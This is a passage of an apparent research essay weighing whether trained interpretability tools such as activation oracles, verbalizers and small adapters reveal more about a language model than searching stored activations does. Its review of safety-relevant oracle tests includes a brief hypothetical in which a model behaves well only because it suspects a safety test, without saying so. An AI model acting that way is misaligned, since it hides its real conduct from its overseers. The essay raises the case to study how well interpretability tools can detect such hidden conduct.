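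SelfIE's output depends heavily on the length of the inserted vector, so Belinda Li and colleagues tried five lengths and kept whichever description scored best. The search had only one attempt, and SelfIE might well have scored lower than the search if it had been limited to one too.

On the simulator score, the explainer trained on 0.8% of the features got 80% of its final result for features and 89% for raw activations. Those scores are about 36 and 44, almost the same as SelfIE's 36.4 and 43.3. So training on the first thousand or so features per layer gained about as much as trying five lengths and keeping the best, and the improvement beyond that came from the other 99% of the data. On similarity to the labels, however, the explainer with the small training set scored about 54 to SelfIE's 40, which we would expect if the early examples mostly teach the model how labels are worded.

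Fine-tuned Qwen shows how much the starting model matters. Trained on the same data, it described held-out features better than either search, but on raw activations it scored 21.1, about half the same-layer search's score. Qwen cannot interpret Llama's activations directly, so the researchers trained a matrix to convert them along with the rest of the model. They trained the matrix only on SAE features, and the conversion it learned evidently did not carry over to ordinary activations.

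The much larger Llama 3.1 70B had the same problem. It scored 12.6 on raw activations when its conversion matrix started from random numbers. When the researchers first trained the matrix to match the two models' activations on ordinary text, the score rose to 33.8. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target model, did about as well as the target model itself. Belinda Li and colleagues call the overall pattern privileged access, meaning that a model can explain its own workings better than other models can. Llama 3 8B's result suggests that the explainer need not be the same model, as long as its activations are similar enough.

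In Qwen, fine-tuning on labelled features worked for features like those in the training set but did worse than a simple lookup on others. Fine-tuning of this kind therefore does not by itself produce a general ability to read activations. That ability seems to come mostly from the starting model, and training makes it more reliable.

A later paper, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), might seem to contradict this. It fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to describe features and checked how often their descriptions agreed with the existing labels. On one set of test features, the 27-billion-parameter model's agreement rate was only 1.6% before fine-tuning, 36.4% after training on 1,500 features, and 52.3% after training on 48,000. But the untrained model was tested with a fixed insertion strength and a prompt it had not been trained on, so its low score may reflect the set-up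 more than what the model can read.

Meng and colleagues also applied their explainer, without further training, to a smaller dictionary for the same layer. It did well, with agreement of 56% to 66% depending on the test set. They present this as evidence that the explainer's ability is not tied to one dictionary. However, two dictionaries trained on the same layer probably share many similar directions, which could also help a search of the old labels. The paper's main experiments do not include such a search.

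### A weak rival

An advocate of retrieval can fairly object that Belinda Li and colleagues used a very simple search, which finds the single nearest feature and repeats its label word for word. If that label is bad, the answer is bad too. If the new vector combines two concepts, the answer can mention only one unless some stored label happens to cover both.

Meng and colleagues inserted two directions at once, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, and their explainer wrote "love of coffee". The simple search would probably have returned only one of the two concepts. But an agent that read the ten nearest labels would find some about love and some about coffee, and could easily combine them. HARP's agent could also remove one concept and search again for the other.

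The search of raw activations was also at a disadvantage because it used the plain inner product, whereas HARP first subtracts the average activation. Without this step, the component that all activations share can push the same few features to the top for very different texts. Activation differences avoid this problem because subtracting one activation from another mostly cancels the shared component. That may be one reason the same-layer search came closest to the trained explainer on activation differences.

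By the working definition, the fine-tuned Llama has beaten two searches of its training data, but a better search might still match it. Gaps of 9 and 11 points are large for an agent to close, though only a test would show whether one could. The 3.4-point gap on differences looks much less secure.

### An adapter too small to memorise

Another way to rule out memorisation is to leave the trained part no room for it. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, kept the language model frozen, which means that its own weights never changed. They trained only a small adapter that alters a vector h before the model receives it. As in SelfIE, the vector takes the place of a word in a prompt that asks for its meaning. SelfIE itself multiplies h by some number α that the user has to choose. The simplest useful adapter learns α and adds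 a learned vector b:

f(h) = αh + b

For activations with d numbers, this adapter has d + 1 parameters, which is 4,097 for Llama 3.1 8B and 8,193 for Llama 3.3 70B. Training adjusts these parameters until the frozen model, given the altered vector, tends to write the right label.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers had an SAE with 61,521 labelled features. If its labels average 40 characters, they take up about 2.5 megabytes, while the adapter's parameters take up about 33 kilobytes even at four bytes each. The way the adapter works is a stronger argument than its size. For any two features h₁ and h₂,

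f(h₁) − f(h₂) = α(h₁ − h₂)

The adapter scales every vector by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount, so it cannot store a fact about any particular feature. Anything specific in a description must come from the vector itself and from the frozen model's processing of it.

The researchers tested the labels in two ways. In generation scoring, a language model writes texts to fit a label, and the hit rate is the share of those texts on which the feature is active. In detection scoring, a language model uses the label to pick out the texts on which the feature is active, and the result is an F1 score with a maximum of 1. The results below are for held-out features of Llama 3.3 70B.

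| Source of the descriptions | Hit rate (%) | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with d + 1 parameters | 66.8 | 0.760 |
| Larger adapter with an added low-rank matrix | 69.7 | 0.747 |
| Existing label and five paraphrases | 60.4 | 0.701 |
| Existing label alone | 50.0 | 0.673 |
| Untrained SelfIE | 48.1 | 0.538 |

The paper's headline figure of 70%, against 50% for the training labels, belongs to the larger adapter, but the smallest one comes close with 66.8%. Each adapter wrote six descriptions per feature, using six different vector lengths, and only the best one counted, so it is fairer to compare them with six paraphrased versions of each label than with the label alone. This reduces the adapters' lead from 17–20 points to 6–9, but their descriptions still score higher than the labels they learned from.

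One feature had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which it shared with 50 other features. Only 2% of the texts written from that label activated the feature. The untrained model's guesses included a small mound of earth and a formal meeting, depending on the vector's length. With an adapter, the same model wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and every text written from that description activated the feature. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a striking case. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they found that for 30 of 4,541 features, every version of the existing label scored zero and a description from the adapter scored 10 out of 10.

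A model can do better than its own training labels because the labels are noisy. Another language model wrote each label from a few examples, and the labels are sometimes wrong. An adapter that learns one rule from thousands of labels cannot copy their individual mistakes, just as a straight line fitted to scattered points can be closer to the truth than most of the points. Belinda Li and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect. Their fine-tuned Llama scored 45.1 on held-out features, compared with 43.3 for the features' own labels.

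A search could average out noise too. If nine of the ten nearest features concern event handling and one has a vague label, an agent reading the list would ignore the vague one. Pepper and colleagues did not compare their labels with this kind of search. Their table also suggests that having only one attempt put the search in the earlier experiment at a disadvantage, since rewording a label five times and keeping the best version raised the hit rate by ten points.

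Much of what the adapter learns is evidently the form of a good answer. Its learned vector b accounts for about 85% of the total reduction in training loss, measured on held-out features of Llama 3.1 8B. Because b is the same for every input, it cannot supply the meaning of any of them. When the researchers gave the adapter a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. When they trained the adapter on labels in capital letters, the descriptions were in capitals but still accurate.

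But changing the form of the vectors can make the model's descriptions much more accurate. In another experiment, the vectors came from prompts like "Tell me about" followed by the title of a Wikipedia article, with the average over all titles subtracted. The researchers matched each description to the closest topic. On topics that were not in the training data, the untrained model's description matched the right topic 1.3% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a (d + 1)-parameter adapter was added. The adapter cannot have learned about those topics, so the frozen model must already have been able to recognise them once the vectors were in a usable form.

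Larger adapters can memorise. An adapter that uses a full matrix instead of the single number α has 16.8 million parameters. When the researchers trained one on SAE features, its loss fell to 0.64 on the training data but only to 1.74 on held-out features, little better than the smallest adapter's 1.79. They compare the result to a lookup table, which is very close to how Balasubramanian and Feizi describe a trained tool. An oracle has far more trainable parameters than even this adapter, so the argument from the smallest adapter's size does not apply to it.

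Pepper and colleagues trained small oracles on the same data by changing the language model's weights. The oracles scored 62.3% on generation scoring for one set of features, compared with 59.2% for the smallest adapter. On the Wikipedia topics, they scored 81.6%, compared with 82.9% for an adapter with a full matrix. At least on these tasks, changing the model's weights adds little to what a frozen model can do with a well-chosen input.

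The smallest adapter weakens the strict version of the database view, because it cannot be a compressed copy of its training data, yet it accurately describes vectors that were not in that data. But it also changes what "training adds something" can mean, since training on activations contributes the scale, the shift and the style of the answer, while the ability to turn a vector into words comes from the language model's original training on text. HARP's agent is also a language model, but it reads only the texts that the search returns, not the activation itself. A search agent that could also consult an untrained reader such as SelfIE would be a much stronger baseline for the adapter.

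An interpretability tool with this much knowledge of its own can be hard to trust. Pepper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which it correctly completes with "Athens", to test whether Plato appears in its activations before it answers. With an adapter trained on the Wikipedia topics, the model's descriptions of its activations named the missing link at least once in 91% of 500 such questions, against 56% without the adapter. Linear probes, which match an activation to the nearest name in a fixed set, reached 86%. All of these figures allow ten attempts at every token and layer. Even on questions where the model succeeded both with and without the adapter, only about 4% of the descriptions written with it contained the name.

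The frozen model also contains the information that Plato wrote *The Republic*, so an activation that represented only the book could lead it to write "Plato", even if the target model had not connected the two. The name usually becomes readable only once the prompt reaches the title, but that would happen whichever model made the connection.

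## The case that current tests mostly measure the input text

Every activation comes from running the target model on a text, and that text often gives away the answer to a question about the activation. A trained tool can then answer correctly by working out roughly what the text was, and a search can do the same by finding similar texts. Either method could win such a test, or the two could tie, without revealing anything about the target model that a person could not learn by reading the text.

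Millicent Li and colleagues argue that popular tests of verbalizers do not require privileged information, by which they mean facts that can be learned from a model's internals but not from its input. Other researchers have since found similar problems when using activation oracles on realistic tasks. In August 2026, a large comparison found that agents with trained tools predicted a model's behaviour no better than an agent that only read the conversation.

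### Answering from the text alone

Millicent Li and colleagues took their first test from earlier work on verbalizers. It covers six kinds of fact, including countries' currencies, the companies behind products and athletes' positions. For example, the target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer gets the activations and a question about the country's currency. Its answer counts as correct if "dollar" appears in the first 20 tokens.

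They tested two verbalizers, both based on the same model as the target. One was fine-tuned on LatentQA and received the activations for every token. The other, Patchscopes, needs no training and received a single activation. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question but no activations. The average scores were as follows.

| Target model | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
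|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

With Llama, the trained verbalizer did better than the control on athletes' sports (0.84 vs. 0.76) and worse on the origins of foods (0.45 vs. 0.58). The control tends to give long answers, so it might have scored higher with a limit above 20 tokens. The Patchscopes scores are unstable. When the researchers reran the Llama test with the same jobs in a different order, the Patchscopes average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

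If a model can do this well from the text alone, a good score on the test is not evidence for or against privileged information. The control is the same model as the target, so when given the text it computes much the same activations that the verbalizer received, and it has the same knowledge about dollars. The tie means that anyone with both the text and the model can do without the verbalizer, but it doesn't show whether the verbalizer found "dollar" in the activations or supplied it from its own knowledge.

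### Rebuilding the text

A verbalizer that never sees the input text could still rely on it if the activations preserve it well enough. To test whether they do, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. Given the activations for every token, it reproduced the test inputs almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely two texts match.

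Another copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and again averaged 0.64. This procedure performs text inversion in two separate steps.

Reconstruction from a single activation was much worse, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. The reconstructed sentences often had the right structure but lacked the key words. Even so, answers based on them averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with an attempt at every layer of the verbalizer, but only about 0.1 with a single attempt.

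Text inversion could therefore account for most of the verbalizers' scores on these facts, although this doesn't prove that verbalizers work that way. A different test is needed to show that they do more.

### Whose knowledge does a verbalizer report?

The original PersonaQA was an attempt at such a test. As in the later version used to test activation oracles, the target model is fine-tuned on biographies and interviews about invented people. The test covers facts from this fine-tuning that neither the prompt nor the verbalizer contains.

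In the basic version, people have the attributes their names would suggest. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes so that names are no guide, and in the fantasy version both the people and their attributes are made up. The verbalizers had not trained on any of this material. Llama's average scores over the six attributes were as follows.

| Version | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
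|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the basic version and 3% of the time in the shuffled one. If it had been reading what the target model had learned, shuffling should have made little difference. When it read activations from the shuffled model, its answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones that model had learned, so its answers were evidently guesses based on the names. Patchscopes kept some of its score on sports and board games, where few answers are likely and its many attempts give it a good chance of hitting the right one.

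The 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment with 200 fantasy people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. This time the verbalizer was also trained on the biographies, before its training on LatentQA, and it averaged 0.24. When the researchers replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the biographies, the verbalizer scored no lower, averaging 0.27.

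Millicent Li and colleagues write that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero on this test. That is a little strict, because a verbalizer that has learned the ten possible answers will sometimes guess correctly. But guessing doesn't explain why the verbalizer scored no higher when the target model knew the facts than when it didn't.

The fantasy scores of zero are harder to interpret. The activations may have contained little information to read, since even linear probes did poorly on the 200 people. The verbalizers were also trained only on LatentQA. Activation oracles, which had broader training, later answered some questions correctly on another shuffled version, and guessing from names does not easily explain this.

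### Oracles in use

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests the released oracles on the kind of work safety researchers would want them for. The main target model was Qwen3 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Almost half of the oracle's answers to 77 questions were too generic to check. When the researchers asked what the model was uncertain about, a common reply was that it was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit nearly any maths problem.

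Other answers were specific and wrong. In one puzzle, someone adds ice cubes to a hot frying pan every minute, and the correct number left at the end is zero because they melt. Qwen had arrived at 20 and was about to reconsider how many minutes had passed. According to the oracle, Qwen lacked information about the number of fish caught on the first day and was considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens". The oracle correctly identified a counting problem but fabricated the details.

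Correct answers were not much more reassuring, because text inversion could explain many of them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why Qwen had stopped and changed course at particular points. They then edited the earlier reasoning to change the reason for the shift, while keeping the words at the point of measurement the same.

In one case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 by rewriting the product as (20 − 3)(20 + 3), and the oracle mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version, Qwen checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer changed to doubts about the other digits. The phrase "units digit" came just before the activations the oracle was given, so the new answer may reflect that text, even though it looks like a reading of the model's state. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 such cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from the text immediately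 before the activations.

Another experiment kept the oracle from relying on nearby words. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases in Qwen's reasoning about the complete problems and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones, so the oracle received activations for identical words in two different situations. For 53 of the 54 phrases, it gave the same answer in both situations about whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. The result would be stronger if a probe showed that the activations differ depending on whether information is missing, because the oracle cannot report a difference that the activations don't contain.

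In a simple arithmetic test, the oracle had to predict Qwen's answer before Qwen wrote it. It kept predicting "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

An oracle can also answer from information in its own weights. Qwen's developers trained it to avoid or deny certain facts about Chinese politics, and Qwen's oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen. On questions about Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, the oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and seven of nine without them. Training it to answer questions seems to have made it less likely to avoid these topics, so it could state the hidden facts without any information from the target. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

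The oracles had some successes that text inversion cannot explain. In one, the researchers added a "pirate" vector to the target's activations, too weak to change its cheerful reply in a way that another language model could detect. The oracle described the target as thinking about the mysteries of the sea. The oracle was also better at identifying the preceding word in Qwen's reasoning than a language model that saw the same few tokens (F1 scores of 0.45 and 0.20). This shows that it used the activations, although what it got from them was more of the input text.

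### Better oracles and AObench

Some of these faults come from the training data. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced LatentQA with questions designed to make text inversion less useful. To create each question, a language model splits a piece of the target's reasoning in two and asks about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

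They also took the context-prediction examples from the target's own reasoning instead of web pages, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and added those activations at twice the strength.

To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests for oracles. Some cover familiar tasks, such as the secret words, and others cover the faults Jakkli and colleagues found. The original recipe scored 0.244 overall, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and all four changes together to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so most descriptions are presumably still rather vague. The score for avoiding false claims rose from 69% to 85%.

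AObench is only partly protected against text inversion. One of the four components of the false-claims score is whether the oracle gets the subject of a problem right, which the oracle can work out from the input text. A better test for text inversion uses the same words from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way. Bauer and colleagues report a significant gain on this test. They are less clear about whether using several layers helps. The paper reports a sizeable improvement from it, but the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports no substantial benefit on later tests.

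Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of the negative results. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy can look close to chance even when they lean more towards "Yes" in the right cases. On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUC was 0.83. This matters for any test scored by accuracy, but Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.60, so the habit of answering "No" cannot explain the gap between the two AUCs. They used a larger target model and only ten prompts of each kind, so chance could have had a large effect on their result.

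The original oracle also did better when it was given more activations. When the task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. It matched Qwen reading the full text with about twenty activations and did better with fifty. This favours the oracle, but Qwen was not trained for the task, and a trained text reader would be a stronger comparison. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the same questions as the oracle, using the preceding text in place of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this early in the project and do not consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, it would be the most direct support yet for the view that these tests measure the input text.

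Repeated sampling can make an oracle's answers more trustworthy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer is plain text with no sign of how certain the oracle is. On the secret words, Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle ten times and kept only answers that appeared in at least eight of the ten samples. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left about four fifths of the cases unanswered.

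### Predicting what an edit will do

Most tests so far use artificial tasks or specially trained models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on odd behaviour that arises on its own in ordinary conversations. Adam Karvonen also led the original work on activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), first runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.

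For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, "max", so when "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameters' names caused this kind of mistake, which Gemma made in 26 of 30 answers with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after they were changed to "a" and "b".

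Each experiment of this kind gives a claim, with a known answer, that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less. After removing vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not replicate, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

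A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult one tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an SAE with labelled features, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

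| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target. Changing the number of consultations made no real difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

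The predictors did pay attention to the interpretability tools. In one case, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The predictor that saw only the conversation noticed this and narrowly favoured the right answer. The other predictor also saw the NLA's descriptions, which were about famous streamers. Because "xqc" is a famous streamer, the descriptions led it to think that Gemma had chosen the name for that reason.

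In another case, the NLA helped by showing that Gemma associated a snippet of code with a particular wrong explanation, regardless of the surrounding text. Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found an NLA description that stated the causal link for only three. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they raised the predictor's AUC by only 0.001 over using the conversation alone.

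A tool might still help by suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this on four published cases where an NLA had helped explain a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, but they were chosen to show what the tool could do.

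### Secrets and scale

The best reply to these arguments is that some facts are not in the input. When a model has learned a secret word through fine-tuning and a user asks for a hint, nobody can find the word by reading the request, but oracles can often name it. The pirate vector was not visible in the text either. The strict version of this third view, that verbalizers only recover the input, is therefore false.

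These successes may not extend to explaining ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that a secret from fine-tuning shows up as an anomaly, a concept that is active in the model but unrelated to the prompt. A tool can find it by listing the active concepts and flagging any that don't belong. The causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt already, among hundreds of other details, and it is hard to tell which detail mattered.

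One can also object that CHIVE favours simply reading the conversation, because its correct answers come from editing prompts and so every true claim has a cause visible in the text. Samuel Marks, who supervised the work, accepts this in a comment on the team's post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, but he still calls it a fair test and thought the tools could have helped on it. He has more hope for them where experiments with prompts are difficult. For instance, a model might behave well only because it suspects a safety test, without saying so. To check this from the outside, researchers would have to fake a dangerous situation convincingly, which is hard. I would give his reservation more weight if the tools had a comparable success in such a setting, but nobody can easily check whether a tool is right in these cases.

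A tool that recovers only the input can still save computation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues mention scanning large numbers of conversations for unusual readings. The target model computes its activations anyway, and an SAE needs little extra computation to process them. An oracle needs more, but its prompt can be a question and a few activations, whereas a language model monitoring the text has to process all of it. Saving computation is a good reason to use a trained tool, but it doesn't affect what the tool can reveal.

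### Consequences for search and for training

The argument weakens several of HARP's results. In the concept-discovery experiment, the graders compared each list of concepts with the document or with people's notes on it, so a language model that had read the document would presumably have scored very well. HARP's large lead there shows that it recovers more of a document's content from an averaged activation than the other methods do. That is an achievement, but it is little evidence of how Gemma processes the document. The concept-detection results have the same weakness, because the concepts are in the texts.

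Tests like these may even favour search, because the records it retrieves are pieces of text, and the nearest ones tend to be about the same subject as the input. Balasubramanian and Feizi could reply that their claim is only about current tools, and that if those tools mostly recover the input, a method that does so with less compute is all the more attractive. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to their secret-word and gender experiments, since the answers were not in the prompts. Those two experiments are therefore better evidence for the database view than HARP's large lead on concept discovery.

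Most of an oracle's training examples are context prediction, which is practice in text inversion. When more of these examples improve an oracle's scores, the oracle may simply have become better at recovering the input, which is a problem for the view that training adds something. Karvonen and colleagues found a related problem when they informally checked whether an oracle could spot false statements in Qwen's description of a film. The oracle found two of the three errors, but asking Qwen follow-up questions worked about as well.

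Belinda Li and colleagues' comparison is less open to this objection. Their explainer received the direction of an SAE feature, which does not come from any single text, so there was no input text to reconstruct. Its lead over search on held-out features therefore cannot be due to text inversion, although some of it may come from the explainer's knowledge of which concepts tend to go together.

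## What "beyond the training data" can mean

Balasubramanian and Feizi ask whether trained tools find anything that retrieval and classical tools could not recover from the training data, but in their abstract they refer more broadly to insights "beyond their training data". A tool could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Other researchers mean other things by "beyond the training data". Karvonen and colleagues want to know whether an oracle can read activations unlike those it was trained on. Millicent Li and colleagues are interested in facts that can't be inferred from the input text. It helps to separate four meanings: the information that goes into a tool, the part of that information that a limited procedure can use, accuracy on cases far from any record, and privileged information about the target model.

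### What goes into a tool

A trained tool's answer about a new activation a depends only on a few things:

answer = g(D, W₀, r, a)

D stands for the training records, W₀ for the tool's weights before this training, and r for the random seed. The seed is unrelated to the target model, so anything the tool gets right about the model, other than by chance, comes from D, W₀ or a.

A general result called the data processing inequality makes this precise. If t(X) is anything computed from X, then

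I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be everything that goes into the tool and Y be any fact about the target model. The tool's answer cannot be more informative about Y than X was, however long the tool is trained, and the same limit applies to a search.

A tool can easily go beyond the records D alone, because the new activation can contain information that D lacks. For example, no training record linked Ahmed Hassan to jollof rice, but the activations of a model fine-tuned on that fact might contain the link.

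The starting weights matter even more, and they differ greatly between tools. An SAE starts from random numbers. The oracle in HARP's experiments started as a copy of the target model, whose weights determine what that model would do with any input. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that this could make oracles much more powerful than SAEs or HARP. HARP's agent has pretrained weights too, but they never process the activation.

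Knowledge in the starting weights can make a tool look better than it is. When Qwen's oracle stated censored facts without receiving any activations, it went beyond its training records but revealed nothing about the target model's activations. A tool built on a language model can therefore very easily go "beyond the training data" in the literal sense.

### Information that a limited procedure can use

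Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. The theory therefore measures the information available to an observer who may use only a certain family V of prediction methods:

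H(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all methods f in V

I(X → Y) = H(Y|nothing) − H(Y|X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that method f gives to the correct answer y after seeing x. If V contains every possible method, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computing something from X can increase the usable information.

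Take the earlier example of Ann and Bob, and suppose each agrees to a plan half the time, independently of the other. The activation has one number for Ann and one for Bob, and Y is whether exactly one of them agrees. The two numbers settle Y completely, so the mutual information is one bit. But a classifier based on a linear probe can do no better than answer "50%" every time, so for linear probes the usable information is zero. Now add a third number, Ann × Bob. Since

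Y = Ann + Bob − 2 × (Ann × Bob)

a linear probe can now get every case right, and the usable information rises from zero to one bit. The multiplication told us nothing new about Ann or Bob. As *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, explains, a computed feature "can only make existing information more usable".

This is the most plausible way for training to add something, but whether it does depends on what the competing search is allowed to do. A search agent with no limits could never lose, because it could train its own oracle on the stored records. One restricted to linear operations would lose to any tool that can multiply two numbers. HARP is in between, with retrieval, linear algebra and a small language model to read the results. Its experiments support a claim about what that combination can extract on four tasks, but not the abstract's broader claim, which omits these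 limits.

Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate usable information from a sample, typically with an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. So an experiment could test whether a tool goes beyond its training data in this sense.

### Eight trillion combinations

Generalisation is accuracy on cases that are far from any record. The usual argument that training should win here is about combinations. Suppose every activation is the sum of 5 directions out of a possible 1,000, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The number of combinations is

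(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion

HARP's store of 26 million activations could hold at most one in 317,000 of these. A dictionary with just 1,000 entries can describe them all, including those that never occurred in training.

If every combination is equally likely, an average of about 16 of the 26 million records would share exactly three directions with a new activation, and the chance that any record shared four is below 2%. A search that repeated the nearest record's text would usually get three concepts right, miss two, and add two that don't belong.

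But an agent can read all 16 records. Each of the five concepts appears in about nine of them, so the agent could notice that more than half mention music. It could then build a music direction, project it out and search again, as HARP does. For this it needs records that contain music, whatever else they contain, and the store has about 130,000. Like a dictionary, a search can therefore cover trillions of combinations because it only needs the individual concepts.

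### Taking an activation apart

HARP's loop closely resembles matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm from the 1990s. Matching pursuit takes an activation and a dictionary of directions, picks the direction whose inner product with the activation is largest in absolute value, subtracts the activation's projection onto that direction, and repeats the process on the remainder. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen directions together after every step, as HARP does. The main difference is that matching pursuit starts with a finished dictionary, while HARP's agent makes each direction as it needs it.

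*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) introduces a tool halfway between a search and an SAE. The tool's dictionary consists of stored activations, each labelled with the prompt and token it came from. To build the dictionary, a program goes through training text and tries to reconstruct each activation from the entries already stored, using matching pursuit. If the error is above a threshold, the program adds that activation to the dictionary.

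ITDA takes about 1% of the time and text that an SAE needs. The researchers replaced a model's activations with each method's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On the Pythia models, ITDA did about as well as SAEs or slightly worse, but on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 it did much worse. The advantage of learned directions over well-chosen records therefore depended on the model family.

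Greedy methods like these can go wrong when directions overlap. Suppose "music" is (1, 0), "law" is (0, 1) and "copyright" is (0.8, 0.6), and a passage about a judge who plays the piano gives the activation music + law = (1, 1). Its inner products with the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.4, so matching pursuit picks copyright, which the passage never mentions. What remains is (−0.12, 0.16), which law fits best. Refitting then gives

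1.25 × copyright + 0.25 × law = (1, 1)

This is an exact match, so the procedure stops. It has found a concept that isn't there and missed music altogether.

An SAE with these three directions could make the same mistake. Its sparsity penalty adds up the coefficients, which come to 2 for the correct answer and 1.5 for the wrong one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard condition that rules such cases out. It requires that, if at most k concepts are active at once, the dictionary roughly preserves the size of any set of coefficients with up to 2k non-zero entries. Two different sets of k concepts then cannot produce the same activation.

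Their estimates also suggest a weakness in HARP's reliance on linear probes. To recover 100 concepts active at once out of a possible million, a non-linear method needs activations with only about 920 numbers, while linear probes need about 20,000. Activations in many language models have around 4,000 numbers.

However, their experiments also count against SAEs. They trained SAEs on data in which, for example, concept A occurred with B and B with C, then tested them on new combinations such as A with C. The SAEs failed. A slower method that works out the concepts in each activation from scratch did almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but it still fell short with the SAE's dictionary because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. A dictionary of 1,000 correct entries would handle all 8 trillion combinations, but training doesn't reliably produce one.

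Repeated search can still miss concepts, for two reasons. First, directions built from a handful of records are only approximate. If the agent's music direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the true one, and music has a weight of 10 in the activation, removing it leaves an error of length 3.1, which could easily hide another concept with a weight of 2. Second, further rounds can't find a concept that is missing from the store. An SAE trained on the same records would miss it too, but an oracle might recognise it from its original training on text.

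### Learning as a kind of lookup

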